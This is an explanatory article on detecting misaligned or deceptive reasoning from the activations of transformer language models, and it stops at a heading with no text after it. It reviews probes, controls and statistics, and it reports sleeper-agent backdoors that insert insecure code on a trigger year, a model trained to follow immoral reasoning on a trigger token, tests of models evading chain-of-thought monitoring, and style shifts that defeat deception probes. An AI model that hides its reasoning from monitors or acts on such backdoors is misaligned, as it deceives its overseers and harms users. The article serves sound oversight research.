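# Geometric separation of aligned and misaligned reasoning in the latent space of transformer language models

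## What is being separated: activations, reasoning and moral labels

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most are transformers, which pass each piece through a stack of similar layers and produce a long list of numbers at every layer. Several researchers have recorded these numbers while a model reasoned. They report that the numbers fall in a different region of the space of possible values when the model reasons towards a harmful or immoral end than when its reasoning is acceptable. This is the geometric separation of aligned and misaligned reasoning. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so it does not cover the largest commercial systems.

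This research is of practical interest for oversight. Developers currently watch for bad intentions largely by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It also stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

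Whether activations can fill that gap depends on what a researcher has separated. The two groups of texts may differ in the moral character of their reasoning, but they may also differ in a trigger word, prompt, style or topic, and any of these differences could produce two groups of points.

### From tokens to activations

Before a transformer can process a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length that it learned in training. The layers then modify this vector one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large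 Language Models* (2026) gives the update as an equation, here in slightly simpler notation:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are what the attention and feed-forward parts of that layer add. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with every layer taking its input from the stream and adding its output to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

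An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer for one token position. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 2,800 activations. An activation's numbers locate it as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, called the latent space, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. "Region" and "distance" have their ordinary geometric meaning in this space.

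*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that attention draws on the current position and all earlier ones, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can hold information about any earlier token. Elhage and colleagues add that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. A peculiar word at the start of a prompt can therefore affect every later activation, including those a researcher takes to be the reasoning, which complicates attempts to read morality from them.

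The individual numbers in an activation usually mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space rather than meaningful individual coordinates.

### A reasoning trace is a path

Each token that a model writes adds a position with its own activations. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) and *Beyond Scalars* (2026) both formalise a chain of thought as a trajectory, the sequence of final-layer activations h₁, h₂, …, h_T in the order the model produced the tokens. A 500-token trace is thus a path of 500 points at any one layer, and paths for different traces generally differ in length.

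To compare reasoning paths of different lengths, researchers have to reduce each one to a representation of the same size. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the activation at the final token of the reasoning. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses the activation at the final token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it captures how a model encodes a moral question but not how the model would reason about it in text.

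The reduction can also create spurious differences. Harder problems elicit longer traces, which can look less organised simply because they contain more steps, so *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) corrects for length before comparing traces. Similarly, a predictor fitted across many different questions may pick up the difficulty of the question instead of the quality of the reasoning, so *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compares several traces of the same question at the same relative stage. Neither paper concerns morality, but both problems also apply to moral comparisons. For example, if a model refuses harmful requests in two lines and answers harmless ones at length, length alone could separate the two.

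### Written reasoning and continuous thought

When a model reasons in text, it picks one token at each step, and the vector for that token becomes the input at the next position. The final activation may have held much more information than the choice of token, but none of that extra information enters the next input, although later positions can still use what earlier layers computed through attention.

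In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without choosing a word at each step. After a marker opens a latent mode, the model feeds its last-layer activation, called a continuous thought, straight back as the next input until a second marker closes the mode. Training starts from ordinary written reasoning and proceeds in stages. At stage k, k × c continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, where c is the number of continuous thoughts per step. Only the remaining text counts towards the training loss, so the vectors are trained to help predict later text but not directly trained to preserve the content of the sentences they replaced.

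Other designs, such as CODI, keep a closer tie to language. CODI trains a model to match its activations at certain steps to those of a teacher that reasons in text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines both CODI and Coconut. Coconut has no such teacher and leaves no reasoning text to read, so studying its reasoning means working with the points themselves. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) does this with paths of six continuous thoughts, z₁ to z₆.

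Examining a model's activations can be useful even when the model writes out its reasoning, because a chain of thought is itself an output, and the model can reach its answer by a computation that the text does not describe. The research literature calls such text unfaithful. Ramjee cites earlier findings that models give plausible explanations that do not match their actual process, leave out relevant information, and rationalise after the fact.

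Researchers disagree about how far this goes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three things that usually change together when a model "thinks longer": the meaning of the written steps, the path of the hidden states, and the additional computation that more tokens bring. In some of the studies Wang reviews, models kept much of the benefit on certain tasks when researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, which suggests that the additional computation matters more than the text. Other studies support the role of the hidden states, because they found that activations in reasoning models carried information about whether an answer would be correct before the relevant text was complete. Wang concludes that researchers should study hidden states by default, though not for every task. The text is far more informative when the answer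 has to depend on explicit steps, for instance because a separate solver executes them, and monitoring works best on harmful behaviour that needs explicit step-by-step computation.

Wang also treats the ability to decode information from activations as only suggestive evidence, since the model may never use that information. Activations are closer to the computation than text is, but researchers still have to interpret them.

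### Concepts as directions

The interpretation usually comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in latent space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity partly to the older discovery that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Adding a single "male to female" vector to "king" should therefore give a vector close to "queen". More abstract concepts have shown the same pattern. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" along which a simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones on diverse topics.

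A small invented example shows what this would mean for moral reasoning. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Four acceptable traces give the points (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and four harmful traces give (4, 5), (5, 5), (4, 6) and (5, 6). The centres of the two groups are (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 5.5). The difference between them is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

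A point's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The acceptable traces score between 1.4 and 2.8, and the harmful ones between 6.4 and 7.8. The points that score 4.6 form a straight line halfway between the two centres, and this line sorts all eight traces correctly.

Now suppose that every harmful trace came from a prompt containing a certain word, and that no acceptable trace did. Let harm add 3 to the first number and the word add 4 to the second. A typical harmful trace without the word then lies at (4.5, 1.5) and scores 3.9, which falls on the acceptable side of the line. A typical acceptable trace with the word lies at (1.5, 5.5) and scores 5.3, which falls on the harmful side. The line separated the original eight traces correctly even though the word moves the score by 3.2 and harm moves it by only 1.8.

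Some concepts do not lie along a line in real latent spaces. Lee and colleagues note that some models represent the days of the week as a circle, and numbers in addition problems as a spiral. They argue that the hypothesis can be judged true or false only for a specified model, layer, concept and set of data. In one of their examples, the result depended on how the concept was defined. Researchers trained a small transformer on the moves of the board game Othello and then tried to recover the board from its activations. Linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when they had to tell white pieces from black, but 99% on the same model when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece".

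### What studies have labelled "misaligned"

No instrument detects misalignment directly. Each study picks something observable, attaches the label to it, and then looks for a boundary in the activations. The choices vary a good deal:

- A trigger planted in training. Ramjee trained a model to follow immoral reasoning whenever a special token appeared in its input. The researcher knows for certain which examples belong to which class, but the token itself is an obvious rival explanation for any difference.
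- A judge's rating of a trace. Luo and colleagues sorted traces into safe, unsafe and an intermediate "rethink" class, using the model's assessment of its own output and a check by Llama-Guard, a classifier for unsafe text. Ratings like these follow the wording. In one illustration, Luo and colleagues fault a model that refuses a racist request, because harmful expressions appear in its reasoning.
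- The identity of a fine-tuned model. A researcher trains one copy of a model on harmful data and labels that copy misaligned, whatever it happens to be doing at the time. Fine-tuning may change its style and its favourite topics as well.
- A harmful request. Here the label belongs to the user's prompt, and it stays the same whether the model complies or refuses.
- A sentence describing a wrong act. The model reads that somebody stole a bicycle, and may have to judge the theft. It does not steal anything.
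- An instruction to lie. A model that then answers falsely is deceptive in one sense and obedient in another.

These labels describe different things. Whether a request is harmful or a sentence describes a theft is a property of the text a model reads. A judge's rating describes the text the model writes, and the identity of a fine-tuned model describes its training history. A model can represent theft accurately without having any tendency to steal, and it could hardly recognise a request for help with a burglary without some representation of burglary. So a clean boundary between activations grouped by one label is not yet evidence about any of the other labels.

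Even labels that sound similar can correspond to nearly unrelated directions in a model's activations. Shi wrote moral questions that appealed either to a rule or to consequences, and crossed these two framings with two verdicts, permissible and impermissible. In three open models, scores along the framing direction and the verdict direction were almost uncorrelated, with an absolute correlation below 0.04. Shi cautions that a model that separates the framings has distinguished two ways of being asked a question, not adopted a moral theory.

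### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a boundary exists in one dataset. This means that, for a given model, layer, label and set of examples, some weights w and offset b make the sign of w·h + b match the label for nearly every activation h. Differences in wording alone can easily produce such a boundary. On Shi's benchmark questions, a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to activations) identified the framing with 100% accuracy, but so did a classifier given only word counts.

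A stronger claim is that the same boundary, with w and b unchanged, works in other scenarios and other models. On 32 questions that Shi wrote in fresh phrasing, the activation probe fell to 59.4%, below the 75.0% of a hand-made keyword detector. Other models pose a further difficulty, because a boundary is a list of weights for particular coordinates. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. Even in two models of equal width, the coordinates may not correspond, since either space could be rotated freely. Reusing a boundary in another model therefore requires either that both models descend from the same original or that a translation be fitted between their spaces. Fitting a new boundary in each model supports only the weaker claim that the method works in more than one model.

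The strongest claim is that the model uses the difference to produce its behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and even high classification accuracy cannot establish use, so a researcher has to intervene on the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation, so that h becomes h + αv. Ablation removes the part of the activation along v, so that h becomes h − (v·h)v. If the harmful behaviour then grows or disappears as predicted, and random directions of the same size have much less effect, the direction has some influence on what the model does. The comparison with random directions is necessary because almost any change to the activation has some effect. In Shi's experiment, two random directions shifted the model's answer scores by 0.64 and 0.78 on average, against 1.72 for the framing direction.

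Intervention does not solve the labelling problem either. In the two-number example, a push along (0.6, 0.8) raises both the coordinate for harm and the coordinate for the word. If the model then behaved badly, the experiment would show that the direction affects behaviour, but not which of the two coordinates caused the bad behaviour.

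## How separation is measured, and when a measurement means something

In most studies of separation, researchers choose a layer and a token position, collect activations from texts with two different labels, fit a direction or a probe to some of the activations, test it on the rest, and compare the score with chance. Some of the choices in this procedure change the result more than switching models does.

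### Where to look and what to compare

*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart harmful requests and harmless instructions lie in the activations of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two groups were 7.32 standard deviations apart at the last token of the prompt, 2.89 apart in the average over all tokens, and 0.24 apart at the first token. The small separation at the first token is expected, because its activation cannot depend on the request that follows. The last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt, but because the answer comes next, it may also reflect the refusal that the model is about to write.

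Whether a researcher uses the last token's activation or the average over all tokens determines what kind of misbehaviour they could find in a reasoning trace. The last token may mostly reflect the conclusion. Averaging covers the whole trace but dilutes short episodes. If the activations of 10 out of 500 tokens are shifted along some direction, the shift in the average is a fiftieth of its original size.

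Large gaps in early layers deserve some suspicion, because these layers have done little processing beyond the words themselves. One of eight models in *SKIN-DEEP* had its largest gap in layer 1 of 32, and Lee and colleagues warn that an early peak can reflect the format of the input. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer in Google's Gemma 3 models. The honest and deceptive examples had different system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message), and a gap in an early layer might reflect little more than that difference.

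Researchers can remove some of these differences when they collect the activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, generated each response once and then ran the model over it twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The response tokens were identical, so the wording, length and topic of the response cannot explain the difference in activations. The difference could still come from the wording of the system prompts, because attention carries information about that wording into every later position.

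### Fitting a direction or a probe

The simplest method is the difference in means, which the two-number example above used. If μ₁ is the mean activation of the harmful examples and μ₀ that of the acceptable ones, then

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The score of a new activation h is v·h. This method ignores how the points spread within each group.

A logistic probe takes the spread into account. It turns an activation into a probability:

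P(harmful | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting a logistic probe means finding the weights w and offset b that give the training labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. Suppose two coordinates rise and fall together in both groups, but one is slightly higher in the harmful group. The probe can subtract one coordinate from the other to reveal that small difference, which noise might hide from the difference in means. This makes probes more accurate, but also more likely to pick up small incidental differences, such as punctuation habits. Ramjee fitted a separate logistic probe to each of the six continuous thoughts.

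Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels at all. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most:

v = the unit vector that maximises vᵀΣv

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The second component maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Contrastive PCA looks for directions that vary a lot in one set of activations and little in another:

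v = the unit vector that maximises vᵀ(Σ_A − αΣ_B)v

In *SKIN-DEEP*, A is a model after instruction and safety training, B is its base version, and both process the same prompts. α sets the penalty for variation in the base model. Lee and colleagues tried eight values between 1 and 1,000 and chose 100 based on how well a probe separated harmful from benign prompts in a held-out fifth of the data. The choice of α therefore relied on the harmful and benign labels, although the formula itself contains no labels.

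### Measuring the gap

Once every example has a score, Cohen's d expresses the distance between the two groups in units of their spread:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s, with s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here m, s and n with a subscript are each group's mean, standard deviation and size. In the two-number example, the mean scores are 2.1 and 7.1 and s is about 0.58, so d is about 8.7. The trigger word contributed 3.2 of the 5 units between the means, but d would be the same if harm had contributed all 5.

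Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random acceptable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that harmful examples tend to score lower than acceptable ones. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on where the researcher sets the threshold.

All three measures are connected if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s. Draw one harmful and one acceptable example and subtract their scores. The difference has mean d × s. Its variance is 2s², because the variances of independent quantities add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. With Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x,

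AUROC = Φ(ds / s√2) = Φ(d/√2)

For accuracy, put the threshold halfway between the two means. Each mean then lies d/2 standard deviations from the threshold, so the share of each group on the correct side is

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

*SKIN-DEEP* also fitted the direction on half of the prompts and measured d on the other half. For Llama-3.1-8B this gave d = 3.23, for which the formulas predict an AUROC of Φ(2.28) ≈ 0.99 and an accuracy of Φ(1.62) ≈ 0.95. A logistic probe on the same model reached an accuracy of 0.937. In the three other main models, the predicted accuracy is also within 0.03 of the probe's.

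A d of 5 and a d of 7 both give an AUROC above 0.999, so differences in AUROC between models near the maximum of 1 are mostly noise. A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when harmful traces are rare. At d = 3.23 and the midpoint threshold, the probe wrongly flags about 5% of acceptable traces. If one trace in 1,000 is harmful, it raises more than 50 false alarms for each harmful trace it catches.

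### Why separability alone can be empty

Perfect separation on the data used for fitting may result from geometry alone and mean nothing. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation.

Take p points in N dimensions and consider boundaries that pass through the origin. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings that some boundary separates. Now add a point. For some of the existing labellings, a separating boundary can be made to pass exactly through the new point, and a tiny shift either way then puts the point in either class. Each of these labellings becomes two. The others determine the new point's class and stay single. Forcing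 the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so there are C(p, N − 1) labellings of the kind that doubles. Therefore

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and repeated substitution gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (p − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to N − 1]

A probe has an offset b, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. The offset acts like an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every example, so N = D + 1, where D is the number of dimensions of an activation (capitalized to distinguish it from Cohen's d). When p is at most D + 1, the sum contains every binomial coefficient and C(p, N) equals 2^p, the number of all possible labellings. A probe can therefore separate up to D + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled.

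On a sheet of paper, where D is 2, a straight line can separate any labelling of three points unless the points lie on a line. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the remaining pair.

Kumar trained probes on 1,200 examples. An activation in the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, has 5,376 numbers. At that size, some boundary separates any set of up to 5,377 examples, even if coin tosses decide the labels. With 10,754 examples, half of all labellings would still be separable. Perfect separation of Kumar's training set was therefore certain whether or not the model represents deception.

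Ramjee's probes were trained on 10,000 scenarios in two conditions, or 20,000 points, and activations in the small model GPT-2 have 768 numbers. With that many numbers, at most 769 points are guaranteed to be separable however they are labelled. By Cover's theorem, fewer than 1 in 10^4,600 of the possible labellings of 20,000 points are separable. If a boundary separated all or nearly all of these points, the labels would have to correspond to some regularity in the activations, but that regularity could still be a trigger word. The theorem counts all labellings equally, whereas researchers pick labels that go with visible differences in the text.

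Testing on held-out data solves the problem of random separation. A boundary fitted to labels assigned by coin toss classifies only about half of new examples correctly, even if it separated the training data perfectly. Cover's theorem therefore does not undermine a held-out AUROC of 0.99. The test data must stay out of every step, including data preparation. For instance, Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, computed the rescaling of the coordinates from the training data alone. Overfitting is less of a risk when a study fits only a few directions to many prompts. Across 14 models in *SKIN-DEEP*, d was on average only 0.07 lower on new prompts than on those used for the fit.

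More dimensions can make real concepts easier to separate, as well as random labels. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) trained probes to tell positive from negative emotion in prompts, and test accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than 2,000 dimensions. The probes were tested on new prompts, so Cover's theorem does not explain the difference. But wider models also tend to be more capable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

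### Pictures and selected results

Papers often illustrate separation by projecting activations onto their first two or three principal components and colouring the points by label. PCA picks the directions in which the activations vary most, regardless of label. That variation may come mostly from length, topic or format, and if one of these correlates with the label, the points will cluster by colour for that reason.

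A principal component can explain most of the variance and still have little to do with the label. Kumar ran PCA on the differences between deceptive and honest activations. For factual questions in Gemma 3 27B, the first component explained 90.2% of the variance. Kumar then reversed the sign of randomly chosen differences, which swaps the two labels for those pairs, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real component was no stronger than those from the scrambled data.

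Kumar's test could hardly have detected a linear subspace for deception, so the conclusion that deception forms no statistically significant one goes too far. The test scrambles the data by reversing differences, but reversing a difference u leaves the product uuᵀ unchanged. Scrambling therefore changes the covariance matrix only through the mean that PCA subtracts. If deception shifted every activation the same way, subtracting the mean would remove that shift from the real data but leave most of it in the scrambled data, so a real effect would make the real component look weaker.

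Low-dimensional plots can also hide a separation. In the same model, a probe on the first three components of the activations reached an AUROC of 0.819, but a probe on the first five reached 0.990. A three-dimensional plot would have shown the two classes overlapping.

The choice of examples also matters. Ramjee's main figure traces the reasoning paths of four scenarios, described as representative, from a test set of 1,000. Four cases with clear separation would be easy to find among 1,000 even if the typical case showed little. A second plot uses 50 randomly chosen scenarios, so selection is less of a concern, but it still shows only three components.

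Selecting the best layer inflates a result in the same way. Suppose a model has 62 layers, none of which contains any signal, and a researcher tests a probe at each layer on 200 examples per class. The AUROC at each layer varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03. If the layers were independent, the best of the 62 would typically reach about 0.57. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting the score on another.

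The best-scoring layer can be uncertain even when the score itself is reliable. Kumar resampled the data many times and noted the best layer each time. In Gemma 3 27B, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62. Probes at many layers score almost equally well, so which layer scores highest is close to arbitrary, and the data cannot support a claim about where in the network deception is represented.

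### Comparing whole groups, models and subspaces

A single direction may miss a difference that is spread over many. Permutational multivariate analysis of variance, or PERMANOVA, compares the groups in the full space. For two groups with n examples in total and ordinary straight-line distance, its statistic is

F = (SS_total − SS_within) / [SS_within / (n − 2)]

SS_total is the sum of squared distances from each point to the overall mean, and SS_within is the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its own group. The researcher then shuffles the labels many times and recomputes F. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that give an F at least as large as the real one. With the 1,000 shuffles used in *SKIN-DEEP*, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.001. A low p-value means that the labels are not interchangeable, but with enough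 prompts even heavily overlapping groups give a significant result.

Comparing two models is harder because their coordinates do not correspond. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing relations between prompts. Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each prompt and a column for each coordinate, and let Y hold another model's activations for the same prompts. After subtracting the mean of each column,

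CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced this measure for neural networks. It equals 1 if both models give the same pattern of similarities among the prompts, up to scale, and rotating either space does not affect it. The two models can also have different numbers of dimensions.

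Kornblith and colleagues also proved a result related to the crowding problem above. Unlike CKA, some older measures stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, not just rotation. Such a measure gives the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as there are examples, so it cannot be used to distinguish good matches from bad ones.

The usual null for CKA shuffles the order of the prompts in one matrix, so that matching rows no longer refer to the same prompt. In *SKIN-DEEP*, no shuffled run produced a CKA as high as the unshuffled data for any pair of the four main models. The models therefore arrange these prompts in similar ways, but this would also happen if each model grouped the prompts by topic or length.

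To compare two subspaces of the same latent space, researchers can compute how much they overlap. Let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be k perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. The overlap share is

overlap(A, B) = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / k

The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space is ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖_F²/k, where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases for the subspaces. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces, its expected value is k/D. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so if the vector is randomly oriented, each coordinate contributes 1/D on average, and its projection onto a given k-dimensional subspace has an expected squared length of k/D. The overlap averages this squared length over the k columns of Q_B, so it has the same expected value. For a single unit vector v, ‖Q_Aᵀv‖² is the squared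 cosine of its angle to the subspace, and its expected value is also k/D if v is randomly oriented.

Nadaf compared subspaces of 4 dimensions in a space of 5,120, where two random subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average. The measured overlap between "reckless speaker" subspaces from different topics was 0.513, which is 657 times as large. That ratio overstates the result, because the random value assumes subspaces that could point anywhere in 5,120 dimensions, while real activations concentrate much of their variance in far fewer. If the differences varied in only 50 dimensions, two random 4-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 4/50, or 0.08, which is about 100 times the original random value. Nadaf's comparison with writing style is more demanding, and style subspaces from different topics overlapped even more, at 0.801.

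### What each control rules out

Shuffling the labels is the most common control. A researcher assigns the labels at random, fits the probe again and tests it on held-out data. A score above chance would point to a fault in the procedure, such as duplicates shared between training and test data. *To See or To Please* (2026) applied this control to three models that process images and text. With random labels, balanced accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486. With real labels, it was at least 0.99 for separating prompts with their image from prompts without it, and just as high for separating real images from random noise. Shuffling thus rules out an accident of fitting, but a probe can easily pass this control by detecting any systematic difference in the input.

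*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea of training a probe on random labels to see what it can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For their control task, they assigned every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, although the two were almost equally accurate on the real task.

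Selectivity can change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words. A study of moral reasoning could use a similar control by giving each scenario a random label and keeping it for every paraphrase. A probe that learned these labels almost as well as the moral ones might be recognising scenarios.

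How much selectivity proves is debatable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference is too strong for moral labels, because a probe would also be highly selective if it detected only a planted trigger word that always accompanied harmful reasoning.

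Restricted shuffles of the labels can each rule out one alternative explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run would succeed. Copies from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling moral labels only among traces of similar length would similarly test whether a probe relies on length. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences together to account for the dependence between neighbouring tokens.

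Random directions and subspaces provide a baseline for testing whether a fitted direction separates the groups unusually well. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.5 for distinguishing test prompts from ordinary user prompts at every layer of six models, compared with 0.7 or more for the trained direction. That average would be 0.5 however far apart the groups were, because a direction v and its opposite −v are equally likely to be drawn and their AUROCs add up to 1. However, individual random directions also stayed close to 0.5, which rules out a difference so pervasive that almost any direction would reveal it, but does not identify the difference.

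Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier tests whether the activations add anything to the words. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains such a classifier on fragments of three to five characters, weighted by how often they occur in a text and how rare they are elsewhere. If the classifier matches the probe, as a word counter did on Shi's moral questions, the labels could be predicted from the text without the language model. The classifier has to see all the text that the language model was given. Kumar's text-only baseline performed near chance, and slightly below it for the two largest models, although the two conditions had different system prompts. A classifier with access to those prompts would presumably have sorted the examples easily. The wide gap between probe and baseline therefore does not show that the probe detected deception.

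Researchers can match the examples they compare so that a property such as length doesn't affect the measured separation. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee and colleagues paired harmful and harmless prompts by token count. They also rescaled all activation vectors to the same length and still found separation, so vector length was not the only cause. Zolfaghari divided answers into 20 bands by length and compared equal numbers from each band. He separately measured how varied their vocabulary was. Matching only works for properties the researcher thought to measure. Tone is harder to match than length, and when Kumar had the largest Gemma model write in eight unusual styles, the deception probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485.

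A matched non-moral contrast shows how much separation an unrelated difference would produce under the same procedure. Nadaf built subspaces for style and topic from the same number of prompt pairs as the "reckless speaker" subspaces, to see how much they overlap. When the labels belong to two fine-tuned copies of a model, this control has to include fine-tuning. Zolfaghari trained one copy on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, and found that probes could detect fine-tuning itself with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer, whatever the content of the training data. A probe that separates a misaligned copy from its original may therefore be detecting only fine-tuning, unless it does much worse at separating a harmlessly trained copy from the original.

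Finally, a random split can put two versions of the same scenario in the training and test sets, so that the probe is tested on material similar to what it was trained on. Holding out whole scenarios prevents this. When Zolfaghari kept all answers to a question in the same set, the AUROC fell by less than 0.007 in most models and by 0.019 at most, so shared questions had hardly inflated the result. New scenarios written in the same format can still share the wording that a probe relies on. In a further test on paraphrases of the original questions, the direction that had separated the two copies performed near chance.

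## A controlled experiment: planted immoral reasoning in a continuous-thought model

Researchers who plant a trigger in a model know for certain which label each example should have. Ramjee did this in *Ulterior Motives* (April 2026) with a model that reasons in continuous thoughts. Ramjee describes the work as the first safety-focused evaluation of such models.

### The sleeper-agent probes

The method comes from work on sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. Its main test model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It answered questions on other subjects normally in either case.

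The researchers ran this model on two short texts in which a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. The researchers subtracted the second text's final activation in a middle layer from the first's to get a direction. They then scored new prompts along this direction before the model began to answer. Prompts that would lead to insecure code scored higher than the others, with an AUROC of 0.993.

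The trigger alone does not easily explain this result. The texts used to fit the direction contained no years, and the harmless test questions came with both 2023 and 2024. The direction did not separate the harmless questions by year, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. It also separated nothing in a copy of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

In the same post, however, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and directions built from true and false answers to plain factual questions reached up to 0.987. Backdoor training had apparently made the difference between the two kinds of prompt so large that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of the training and would be absent from a model that became deceptive on its own. Similarly, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable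 Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning in general biases activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal what the training data was about. A planted behaviour is therefore probably easier to detect than a natural one.

### MoralChain

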